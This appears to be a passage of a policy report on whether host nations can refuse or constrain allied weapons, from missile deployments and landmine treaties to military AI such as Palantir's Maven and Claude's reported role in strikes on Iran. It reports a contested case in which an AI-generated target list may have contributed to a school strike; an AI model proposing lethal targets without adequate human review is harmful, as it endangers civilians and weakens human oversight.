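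The outcome fits the pattern, because Japan had an alternative to basing the system on land and the objections came before construction. But Aegis Ashore was a Japanese purchase for Japanese forces, so cancelling it did not mean refusing an American deployment. The main dispute was between Tokyo and the prefectures. Kono gave technical and financial reasons, but the falling booster became a reason to cancel only because local opposition had forced the ministry to promise where it would land.

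### Typhon in the Philippines and Japan

Typhon is a closer parallel to the earlier missile disputes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Typhon Mid-Range Capability (MRC) System* (2026), a battery has four trailer-mounted launchers and an operations centre, and fires Tomahawk cruise missiles and SM-6 missiles. The US Army took Typhon to the northern Philippines for an exercise in April 2024. This was the first time the United States had deployed abroad ground-launched missiles that the INF Treaty had banned until it ended in 2019, according to Liang's *U.S. Sends Once-Barred Missiles to Philippines Exercise* (2024).

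The launcher was due to leave the Philippines later in 2024, according to ABC News' *US missile deployment to Philippines 'incredibly important' for combat readiness*, but it stayed. In January 2025 the US Army moved it to another site on the island of Luzon. American officials said they had coordinated every aspect with Manila and that the move did not mean the launcher would stay permanently.

China demanded the removal of the US Typhon missile system from the Philippines. A Philippine presidential adviser replied that it would stay, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Typhon missile system to stay in Philippines, says Marcos adviser* (2025). Later that month, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. offered to send it back if China stopped its aggression in the South China Sea. China did not accept the offer, in which Marcos used an American weapon as a bargaining chip, as the Dutch had with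 the neutron warhead.

Manila has since moved towards accepting more missiles. In February 2026 its ambassador in Washington, Jose Manuel Romualdez, said that officials had discussed deploying "upgraded" launchers that year, in the hope that the Philippines could later acquire its own (PBS News, *U.S. plans to deploy more missile launchers to the Philippines*). The Philippine military supported further deployments, provided they complied with Philippine law and existing agreements (Manila Bulletin, *AFP backs increased US missile deployments to Manila*, 2026). On 5 May American and Philippine soldiers fired a Typhon in the country for the first time, launching a Tomahawk missile from Tacloban at a target in Fort Magsaysay on Luzon (Lee-Brago, *US fires missile during Balikatan*, 2026).

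The United States first showed Typhon in Japan in September 2025, at a Marine Corps base in Iwakuni. A Tomahawk fired from there could reach China's eastern seaboard or parts of Russia, according to TimesLIVE's *US Typhon missile system's presence in Japan sharpens Asia arms race* (2025). In 2026 the launcher was at Kanoya, a Japanese naval air base, for exercises between June and September. The two governments then agreed to store it at Kadena, the American air base on Okinawa.

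Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base* reports that Japan's defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said the missile system's storage at the base was not permanent and that no unit would be stationed there to operate it. Kadena's mayor, Hiroshi Toyama, demanded that the government withdraw the plan. Nobody had specified how long the storage would last, and Toyama feared it would become permanent, according to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026).

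The launcher had arrived by 23 October. The defence ministry's Okinawa office would not give the arrival date or the number of launchers because these concerned American operations, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *美军“堤丰”系统运抵日本冲绳嘉手纳基地* (2026).

Neither national government objected to Typhon, and the protests have so far changed little, which fits the pattern. But this is an easy test. A harder one would come if Manila or Tokyo asked the United States to take the launchers away. The United States would then want another site within range of the same targets, and each country is an obvious substitute for the other, so each has weakened the other's leverage by hosting Typhon. The US Army also wants a smaller, more easily deployed launcher, which would make any single host easier to replace.

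The word "temporary" may still help the hosts, since it gives them a chance to ask for the launcher's removal without breaking an agreement. But the Philippine deployment began as part of an exercise and has lasted more than two years, so Toyama's suspicion is reasonable.

### Plans dropped before anyone could refuse

All these disputes became known because someone made a request and someone else objected. A list of them therefore omits the requests that Washington never made because it expected a refusal.

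According to Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, officials first discuss an operation among themselves and may sound out the host in private. They make a formal request only if the answer seems promising. In declassified documents and ten detailed case studies, Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that Washington occasionally decided not to ask, especially when a request might have endangered its peacetime bases.

The main result would hold unless the United States had dropped many requests before making them. If it had dropped as many as hosts formally refused, the approval rate would fall from 90 to 86 per cent. About 140 dropped requests, two and a half times the number of recorded refusals, would lower it to 80 per cent. But a count gives a bombing campaign the same weight as a relief flight, which hosts approve almost automatically, and a few abandoned combat plans could matter more than hundreds of approved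 aid deliveries.

Nobody has made a comparable count for weapons. The clearest examples of officials expecting a refusal involve weapons that were already controversial, such as the neutron warheads that Reagan kept in the United States. If officials ruled out a less famous weapon at an early meeting, historians may have no reason to look for that decision.

Even when a decision is documented, the public record may not show whether expected objections influenced it. In 1957, NATO's supreme commander said he saw no particular reason to put missiles in Norway or Denmark. He may have meant it, or he may have known that both governments would refuse and preferred not to ask.

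Quiet acceptance can also be missing from the record, as it was for decades in Greenland. A sample of public disputes therefore leaves out both the weapons that hosts quietly kept out and those they quietly let in. Nobody knows which group is larger, so the eight disputes are better evidence of how objections work than of how often they succeed.

### When the weapon was already losing its value

After an ally objects, a government may also give up a weapon because it no longer wants it much. This may be true of the end of nuclear flights over Greenland, the removal of tactical nuclear weapons from American ships and part of the Dutch cut in nuclear tasks. In each case the objection and the military's own plans pointed to the same result, so the result alone does not show which caused it.

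What the deploying state gave up is better evidence. Norstad would not have moved 200 aircraft out of France if he had thought their mission unimportant. American officials argued for months against giving Italy a right of consent before they granted it, and the weapons stayed in service. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh apply a similar test to peacetime bases, counting only changes that were at least partly involuntary for the United States. They also exclude protests, which show that people opposed a base but not that their opposition had any effect.

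Allied objections can still matter when a weapon has little value, because they may be enough to stop a doubtful programme even if they could never stop an essential one. German reluctance probably hurt the replacement for Lance, which already had doubters in the US Army and Congress, more than it would have hurt a programme with firm support in Washington. The neutron warhead was similarly vulnerable because Carter had his own doubts about it.

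## Where allied consent enters the deployment of military AI

A host government can see a bomber on its runway and can refuse to let a missile battery unload. Artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, is often deployed as software that may run on servers in one country, use data from a second and help pick targets in a third. A partner state's ability to refuse therefore depends on where the system runs and what it needs from that state.

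### Three kinds of military AI

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems sort data and propose targets or plans, which human commanders accept or reject. Both rely on sensors, recordings, cables and data centres for their data and computing.

| Kind of military AI | Where it sits | What a partner state supplies | What it could withhold | What it could not prevent |
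|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | At a base or on a ship | Land, storage, runways, ports, airspace and radio frequencies | Entry, testing or take-off | Use from another country |
| Decision-support systems | On remote servers, with users at headquarters and bases | Intelligence, staff, communications links and bases for the strikes | Its own data and staff, and its bases | Use of the system with other data and other bases |
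| Data and computing | In data centres, cables and sensors, many of them commercial | Sites, electricity, cable landings and legal permission to process data | Permits, power and permission | Transfer of the data to another country |

A host government can treat an autonomous weapon at a base much as it treats a missile or a remotely piloted drone. It can keep the weapon out or demand a say over each flight, as Italy did with American drones at Sigonella. But the government would find it harder to know what it had admitted, because a software update could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous after its arrival without changing how it looks.

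An autonomous weapon has to do much of its computing on board. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary by Hiebert published by the Canadian research institute CIGI, reports that OpenAI's head of national security made this point when she defended her company's military contract. Such a weapon might not need the constant data link that piloted drones have through Ramstein, so a host country would have one less thing to withhold. Few hosts have faced this decision yet. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but were not widely used.

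The data and computing behind military AI can be housed in an ordinary commercial data centre, which needs planning permission and electricity but no basing agreement. The officials who approve the building may never learn that a foreign army is a customer. If the host government finds out, it can apply its data protection law or pressure the company, but the army can often move the data elsewhere.

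### How the Maven Smart System works

The main American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage of the Middle East and find possible militant hideouts. The current system covers much more of the work that leads to a strike. The steps below follow the description in Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, an article for the Arms Control Association:

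1. Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield.
2. The software identifies possible targets. Commanders can ask for a list by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have it ranked by importance.
3. For each target, the system finds the unit in the best position to attack and proposes a plan, including the direction of attack and the munition.
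4. Officers review the target, and a commander can order the strike from the same screen.
5. After the strike, the system goes through damage reports and produces new target lists within minutes.

Maven is a platform on Amazon's cloud that combines many tools, and some tasks are more automated than others. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by the American company Anthropic. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, warns against imagining a single algorithm that takes in raw data and returns an approved target. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems.

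An ally can share intelligence for the first step and let the aircraft use its runways for the strike. It has no automatic role in the fourth step, where officers approve the target. If it withheld its intelligence, Maven would still run, but with less complete information.

### Maven in the war on Iran

American and Israeli forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* (2026), Claude suggested target coordinates and ranked strikes in real time, which compressed weeks of planning. RUSI is more cautious, saying that AI seemingly made possible a pace of precision strikes it considers unprecedented in modern American history, but that the degree of human oversight is unclear.

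The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. That count does not separate the targets the software had proposed from the ones that officers had chosen before the war.

On the first day, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people by Klare's count, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Klare reports that, according to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, the site had also ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and blamed human error in wartime.

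RUSI also blames faulty data, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped track or model the target or match a weapon to it. The explanations are compatible, because if someone fails to update a map, the software receives a false target, and a reviewer with little time may not notice. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told a newspaper that human approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply relied on the machine.

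Newsweek reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. A host government, being outside the American chain of command, would have had even less chance of finding out.

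The terms that Britain, Spain and Italy announced for their bases during the war did not deal with AI. Britain's limit on the purpose of strikes applied to every target, whether or not the Americans had used AI to find it.

The public record does not establish that these governments consented to AI targeting. They may have raised the issue in private, classified agreements may cover it, or nobody may have thought to ask about it. The Gulf governments denied allowing any attacks from their territory, so their public statements offer even less evidence of what they accepted.

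### NATO's version and the choice of suppliers

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took about six months from the first statement of requirements, very fast for NATO. By July 2026 NATO was introducing the system to watch Russian forces near its eastern border, according to the Ukrainian news report *НАТО включає штучний інтелект Palantir для моніторингу російських військ* from РБК-Україна. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, discussed its difficulties in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*.

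NATO's top commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, said he had "yet to find anything" that could combine such diverse data as flexibly, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

While allies that host American weapons may fear their use, an ally that runs its headquarters on Maven may fear that Washington will cut off its access. Palantir has assured Europeans that neither it nor the American government could switch off NATO's system (Seyfferth 2026, *Palantir versichert Europa*). The German armed forces were nonetheless doing without the software.

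Poland made the opposite choice. On 27 November 2026 it signed a five-year contract for Maven worth about $300 million, according to The News International's *Poland signs major $300 million contract with Palantir over five years* (2026). The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that all keys, servers and information would remain the exclusive property of the Polish armed forces. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) also reports the contract.

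*Poland Signs $300 Million Palantir Deal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ministry also said Palantir would have no remote access and could not view Polish military data, and that a human commander would always make the final decision on a target. Such terms would make it hard for Palantir to read Polish data or turn the system off from outside, but Poland would still lose access to new versions of the software if Palantir or a future American government stopped supplying them.

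Britain also stayed with Palantir, awarding it a follow-on agreement in January 2026 for data analysis that supports "live operational decision making", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026). The United States encourages such purchases through an export programme, created by presidential order in July 2025, that promotes American AI packages to allied countries. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, the programme also aims to spread American rules for AI along with the technology.

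Several other allies are looking for European suppliers:

- **France** is developing a military AI platform called Arcadia, with several suppliers, and wants a version ready for use in the field by mid-2027.
- **Germany** plans to deploy a system to combine military data from 2027. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Palantir was not on the shortlist. The remaining candidates could not match its software but should provide about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year.
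- **The Netherlands** uses some Palantir software but wants a European alternative within two years. Its arms procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said that Europe had the knowledge but that it was "very fragmented".

In July 2026, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed a declaration on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, according to *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both countries' intelligence agencies had already replaced Palantir with the French company ChapsVision.

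These governments cited national control over data and reliable supply more than concerns about how the United States fights. A German system would let the German government decide how its own forces use AI, but American units in Germany could still use Maven, and German officers at NATO headquarters may have to use NATO's version.

### Rules for an ally's own forces

In October 2021, NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI. Under these principles, military AI should be lawful, reliable and governable, people should remain responsible for it and be able to understand and trace its results, and its makers should reduce bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that users can detect unintended behaviour and deactivate the system. But the principles do not give any ally the right to inspect another's software or forbid its use.

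Some members have national rules as well. An American directive, updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not ban autonomous weapons, though many need approval from senior officials. Britain's 2022 policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". France has ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons but not weapons with some autonomous functions under human command.

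RUSI notes that this flexible wording protects human judgement without requiring strict human control of every battlefield action. The rules also bind only the armed forces that adopted them, wherever they operate, so an American crew at a British base works under American rules. Those rules may be loosening. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to identify and remove bureaucratic barriers to military AI, according to Hiebert.

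The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The Heinrich Böll Foundation criticises this exclusion as a political decision that has never had serious democratic scrutiny. It also objects that nothing deals with military systems that later move into civilian life, but this is overstated, because under the Act's preamble a military system comes under the law if someone uses it for civilian purposes or policing. A host government still cannot invoke the Act against Maven or an autonomous drone that an ally uses only for war.

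In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states, including allies, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed to review the legality of military AI, test it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that states endorsed from November 2023 left this out. The declaration is not legally binding and does not mention host-nation rights.

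The United States has since moved away from some of these efforts. In 2024, it was among more than 60 countries that endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed "Pathways to Action", which was meant to turn earlier principles into practice. Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed, but the United States and China declined. Some of the main European hosts of US forces have therefore endorsed commitments on military AI that the United States has not.

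United Nations (UN) talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the conference of November 2026, Belgium, which hosts American nuclear bombs, joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing to open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

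The proposal failed, and on 21 November the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. ABC News reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favourably. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so for now a host that wanted to exclude them would have to rely on its own law and its basing agreements.

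### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known attempt to restrict American military AI in 2026 came from Anthropic, an American company. The Pentagon wanted it to accept a contract allowing the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance within the United States and fully autonomous weapons. According to Hiebert, it objected to autonomous weapons only until its models were reliable enough that the weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers.

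President Donald Trump announced that the Pentagon would stop working with Anthropic, which he called a "radical left, woke" company, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). On 27 February Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that he did so hours before the first strikes on Iran, for which American forces used Anthropic's tools.

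The formal notice followed on 4 March, and the Pentagon had six months to remove the company's products, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Officials had previously used the label only for companies with foreign owners. On 26 March a federal judge blocked the designation while the lawsuit continued, finding that the government had retaliated against the company and probably broken the law.

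The Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI to replace Claude on the day Hegseth acted. OpenAI accepted any lawful use but would provide its models only through the cloud, which it said would keep them out of weapons and sensors. That condition does not prevent a model from proposing targets to a commander, as Claude reportedly did through Maven. Removing Claude took longer because it was already part of classified systems and the staff who used it had to change how they worked.

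European governments said very little about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The Heinrich Böll Foundation attributes this partly to their reluctance to strain the alliance further while Trump was threatening to leave NATO. A researcher in Brussels called for a stronger response, arguing that the case set a dangerous precedent for European security (Goutbeek (2026), in *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond*).

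Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits, they would have given allies little protection. The ban on domestic surveillance did not cover people outside the United States, and neither limit stopped commanders from using Claude to help plan strikes on Iran.

### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance data

In August 2025 The Guardian, together with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Most of the recordings were in a data centre in the Netherlands, with a smaller share in Ireland. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the calls to help prepare air strikes in Gaza.

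Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reports, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. It had therefore disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company had reviewed its own business records but not the customer's data, so it learned what was on its servers mainly from journalists.

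The decision applied to certain services for one unit, and Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Dutch nor the Irish government had made Microsoft act. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate whether Microsoft had processed the data unlawfully.

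## Could partner states constrain military AI? The argument tested

Allied governments have kept missiles off their soil and turned bombers away from their runways. The argument that they could constrain military AI in the same way has four premises:

1. The deploying state needs something that the partner controls.
2. The partner can tell that the deploying state is using AI, and how.
3. The partner would object to that use.
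4. Refusal would cost the deploying state more than finding a substitute.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. A host that knows about the drones and dislikes them achieves little if they can move to a neighbour's base. Having the only suitable runway also changes nothing if the host approves of the flights.

### What the deploying state needs

An autonomous strike drone still needs a base within range of its targets. But it may not need a relay station like the one at Ramstein, and its planning software can run in any country with a good data centre.

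On the other hand, AI needs data. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2020) explains that software for spotting missile sites must learn from many images of known sites and needs a steady supply of new images once in service. Some allies are better placed than others to collect data on a shared rival. Allies usually give each other finished intelligence reports, which leave out how they obtained the information. AI may need the raw files, in far larger quantities, and these can reveal what a country's sensors are able to detect.

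A partner can withhold such files without announcing a refusal. But it has to do so before a model is trained on them, because it cannot take back what the model learns from them.

### What the host can find out

New Zealand could at least look up whether a class of warship was able to carry nuclear weapons, but a host can learn much less about a drone's software from its type. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of the loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then crashes into it. Some can attack with a person's approval on one mission and without it on the next. If a host asks whether such a drone is autonomous, a truthful answer may be out of date a week later.

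Updates cause a similar problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the American directive on autonomous weapons calls for a review after a "substantial" change to a model but does not define the term. American officials could therefore install new software without considering the drone a new weapon, and so see no reason to tell the host. Even full access to the software might not help the host much, because nobody can reliably predict how a neural network will behave in unfamiliar conditions by examining its inner workings.

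A host can respond by putting the burden of proof on its ally, as New Zealand does with ships. It could demand a written statement of what the system may do without a person's approval, and refuse entry if the ally doesn't provide one. A false statement would be risky because such secrets often come out, but Danes did not learn about the nuclear weapons in Greenland until 1995. In practice, a host will know about as much as its ally agrees to disclose, so the second premise is the weakest of the four.

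### Whether allies would object

Lin-Greenberg thought a host country might bar AI weapons from its territory. He cited a survey in which 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. The two allies together hosted more than 60,000 American troops, and he suggested that either government might oppose the use of such weapons from its soil in a future war.

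Those figures date from before 2020. In a poll by the research company Ipsos in the winter of 2020–21, 61 per cent of adults across 28 countries opposed the weapons. Both polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have changed opinion in either direction. Neither included a question about weapons at a foreign base.

Public opposition also need not lead a government to refuse a deployment. Most Germans oppose the use of nuclear weapons, yet Germany still hosts American bombs. People who dislike machines that kill on their own may not mind software that advises an officer, though Lin-Greenberg notes that the public often confuses the two.

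Allies also differ widely in how much they trust the technology. In a 2018 survey that he cites, 13 per cent of Japanese and 17 per cent of South Koreans said they trusted AI, compared with 40 per cent of Poles and 43 per cent of Turks. Poland has since bought Maven. If one ally refused an AI system, the United States could probably find another that wanted it.

### What a refusal would cost

The United States could probably move a targeting program out of a country as quickly as Unit 8200's recordings were moved out of the Netherlands, so a host's refusal to house one would usually cause only a few days' delay and some expense. Refusing the aircraft that carry out the strikes would be a greater obstacle if few other countries lay within range of the target.

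Lin-Greenberg warns that AI will leave allied governments less time to talk, because it finds targets sooner and passes them to weapons faster. He compares this with the 1970s, when NATO's analysts cut their estimate of how long the Warsaw Pact needed to prepare an attack from 30 days to 14. That would have left allied leaders four days to decide on a response, instead of a week. NATO reacted partly by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for politicians. For missile defence, it later considered letting commanders fire at incoming missiles under rules agreed in advance.

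Lin-Greenberg proposes a similar delegation for combat at "machine speed", but admits that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want. If allies follow this advice, a host would consent only once, when it approved the rules in peacetime, so it would have to foresee which operations it might later dislike. A slow answer from a host could still delay an operation, as some Americans fear Japan's would in a war over Taiwan. But a commander with only minutes to act could also most easily justify not asking the host.

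### A hypothetical: autonomous drones at an allied base

Suppose the United States wants to keep 60 autonomous strike drones at an air base in an allied country. The drones can hit targets up to 1,000 kilometres away and use onboard software to recognise vehicles and missile launchers. A planning program in a commercial data centre in a second country sets their search areas. American officers at a headquarters in a third country approve each mission, but not each target. The basing agreement covers "aircraft" and does not mention autonomy.

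| Part of the system | What the host could block | What it could not see | What the United States could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Entry, storage, test flights and take-off | Whether an update had changed what they attack without approval | All 60, to another base within range |
| Planning program | Nothing, since it runs abroad | Which targets it proposed, and why | The whole program, to another data centre |
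| Data links | Cables and radio frequencies on its territory | The content of encrypted messages | Most of the traffic, to satellites |
| Host's own intelligence | New deliveries | What the software had learned from earlier ones | Nothing, so it would need another source |
| Officers who approve missions | Nothing, since they work abroad | How long they spent on each mission | The officers, to any headquarters |

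Suppose a host nation lets in American drones in May, on condition that a person approves every target. In August, engineers install an update in case an enemy jams the radio link. A drone that loses contact can now attack targets from a list on its own. The aircraft look the same, and nobody at the base tells the host. The host now has a different weapon from the one it agreed to, and the United States never asked it to accept the change.

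In September, war breaks out 900 kilometres away, and the host refuses to let the drones take off. It can enforce this because its own controllers run the airfield, and a drone needs the runway as much as a bomber does. But if a neighbour at a similar distance from the war offers its base, the drones could move there within days, and the refusal would change only where the strikes begin. If every country within range refuses, the United States has to use ships or long-range bombers and loses the advantage of large numbers of cheap aircraft.

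The country with the data centre has its own reason to object, since its government might not want an enemy to consider a commercial building near one of its cities a military site. Under the laws of war, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that nobody has settled how this applies to AI models and the computers that run them. But the government may not know that the planning program is there, and if it orders the company to stop, the program can be moved elsewhere. The two hosts could do more together than alone, but only if each knew what the other was supplying.

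### Landmines and cluster munitions

Partner states could also ban a type of weapon by treaty and then ask a country outside the treaty to keep it off their soil. They have tried this twice, with the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which outlawed most weapons that scatter smaller bombs over a wide area. The United States joined neither treaty, but most of its NATO allies joined both.

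American mines were already in several member countries. Landmine Monitor's *Stockpiling and Transit of Foreign Antipersonnel Mines* (2002), a fact sheet by campaigners for the ban, reports how many there were and what each host country said about them.

| Host | American mines | Host's position |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 123,000 | They had to leave by March 2003 |
| Japan | 115,000 | Not under Japan's jurisdiction or control |
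| Germany | 112,000 | Not under Germany's jurisdiction or control |
| Qatar | 11,000 | None stated |
| Britain (Diego Garcia) | 10,000 | Not under Britain's jurisdiction or control |

The Mine Ban Treaty requires members to destroy mines under their "jurisdiction or control", and governments interpreted these words to suit themselves. Norway agreed with the United States on a deadline for removing American mines, and Landmine Monitor (2004) reports that they were removed in 2002. American mines had already been removed from Italy and Spain. Germany, Japan and Britain remained members of the treaty while letting the United States keep its mines there.

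Norway got rid of weapons that were already on its soil, which no host clearly managed in the nuclear disputes. It helped that the United States could store mines elsewhere, and that Norway faced a legal deadline whatever Washington thought. The Norwegian government could present the removal as a treaty duty rather than as distrust of an ally.

The results for cluster munitions were similarly mixed. The United States removed its stocks from Norway in 2010, and Britain announced that year that no foreign stocks remained on any British territory, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*. But according to leaked American cables from 2008, the United States also had stocks in Germany, Italy and Spain, Japan believed it could not compel American forces to act, and Qatar, which had not signed the convention, "may be unaware" of the weapons on its territory.

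Germany's position became awkward after the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023. Annalena Baerbock, the foreign minister, said that Germany opposed the transfers. A year later, the US Army confirmed to German television that it stored such shells at Miesau, in south-west Germany, and the broadcaster found that some had gone from there to Ukraine (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Germany's defence minister said he could not confirm that there were any on American bases. According to the US Army, however, the German armed forces received documents listing each shipment's contents, so the government could have known about the shells.

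Both treaties also had to address joint operations. The United States stayed out of the negotiations on cluster munitions, but it lobbied its allies to protect their ability to fight alongside American forces. Article 21 of the convention allows members to join operations with non-members "that might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Members still may not use cluster munitions themselves, or ask for their use where they alone choose the weapon. In a guide to the convention, Human Rights Watch (2010) argued that the ban on assisting prohibited acts still applies in such operations. The organisation later counted at least 35 members that consider it illegal to let another country store cluster munitions on their territory or move them across it.

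The Mine Ban Treaty left a similar gap. In 2002, Landmine Monitor listed 13 members that thought it banned the transit of foreign mines. Canada, Germany, Japan and Norway thought it did not, so even Norway, which had the American stocks removed from its depots, might have let other mines pass through. When the US Army sent Task Force Hawk to Albania in 1999, its engineers took anti-personnel mines with them. Most of the army units came from bases in Germany, which had already joined the treaty, and Albania had signed it.

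A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably include an exception like Article 21, because allies would still want to fight alongside the United States. A member could then refuse to buy such weapons and still send officers to a headquarters that used them. Members would also find it even easier to deny "jurisdiction or control" over a program on a foreign company's server than over 112,000 mines in a depot.

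Members can also leave. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Poland left last, on 20 February 2026. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, which legal experts and the United Nations say the treaty does not allow.

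All five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty share a border with Russia or its ally Belarus. Some plan to rebuild their stocks, and Poland has said it might need a million mines for its borders, according to FCNL, an American Quaker lobby group. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production of mines to the deaths and injuries of at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

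The bans have still restrained most of their members. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in September that there had been no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since countries adopted the convention in 2008. The treaties have limited members' own armed forces more than allies' weapons on their territory, and have worked least well where governments expected to need the weapons themselves.

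### Conditions a host could set

Hosts could also admit AI systems under conditions, as Italy did with American drones at Sigonella. A basing agreement could require the host's consent for some software changes. Japan's 1960 notes require consultation on "major changes" in equipment, and a modern version could cover any update that lets a system do more without a person's approval. No published basing agreement appears to contain such a clause.

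The clause would need a definition that an engineer could apply. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra oversight for systems that cannot work without AI methods such as neural networks and that use AI to help select targets or advise on the use of lethal force. That definition would cover the drones and the planning program in the hypothetical case. It would also cover Maven, so the United States would have good reason to resist it. A clause limited to weapons in the host's territory would be easier to agree on but would not cover the planning program.

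To judge the AI, a host would need test results from conditions like those where the drones would fight. AI that performs well in one landscape can fail in another, so tests in a mild European climate may reveal little about how it would perform in a desert. The deploying state would object that the details could help an enemy. Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that governments could agree on common tests without revealing sensitive information, with each government testing its own systems. This would protect secrets, but the host would have to rely on its ally to report the results honestly. The host could reduce that problem by choosing some of the test scenarios and sending observers.

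After a strike, a host could use logs of what the system detected, proposed and attacked to check whether its ally had kept to the terms. Britain has not shown that it could check this for the bombers at Fairford. The deploying state would be reluctant to share the logs because they also reveal how its sensors work and where its intelligence comes from.

Cryptography might help with both problems. Lin-Greenberg suggests pooling intelligence about possible targets through secure multiparty computation, in which several parties put secret data into a calculation and see only the result. In principle, a host could use the same method to check a strike list against its own list of schools and hospitals without either side revealing its list. The host would learn that a strike broke the terms, but not necessarily why.

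A host could also insist that its own officer approve every strike launched from its soil. American commanders would object that this takes too long. They would be right about shooting down incoming missiles, and a host could exempt missile defence. The objection is weaker for planned attacks, because a drone flying 1,000 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour takes 75 minutes to arrive.

The number of strikes may be a bigger problem than their speed. The attacks on Iran averaged about 340 targets a day. If a tenth of them had started from one host country, an officer on a 12-hour shift could have spent about 20 minutes on each. An officer responsible for all of them would have had two minutes for each, too little to check much.

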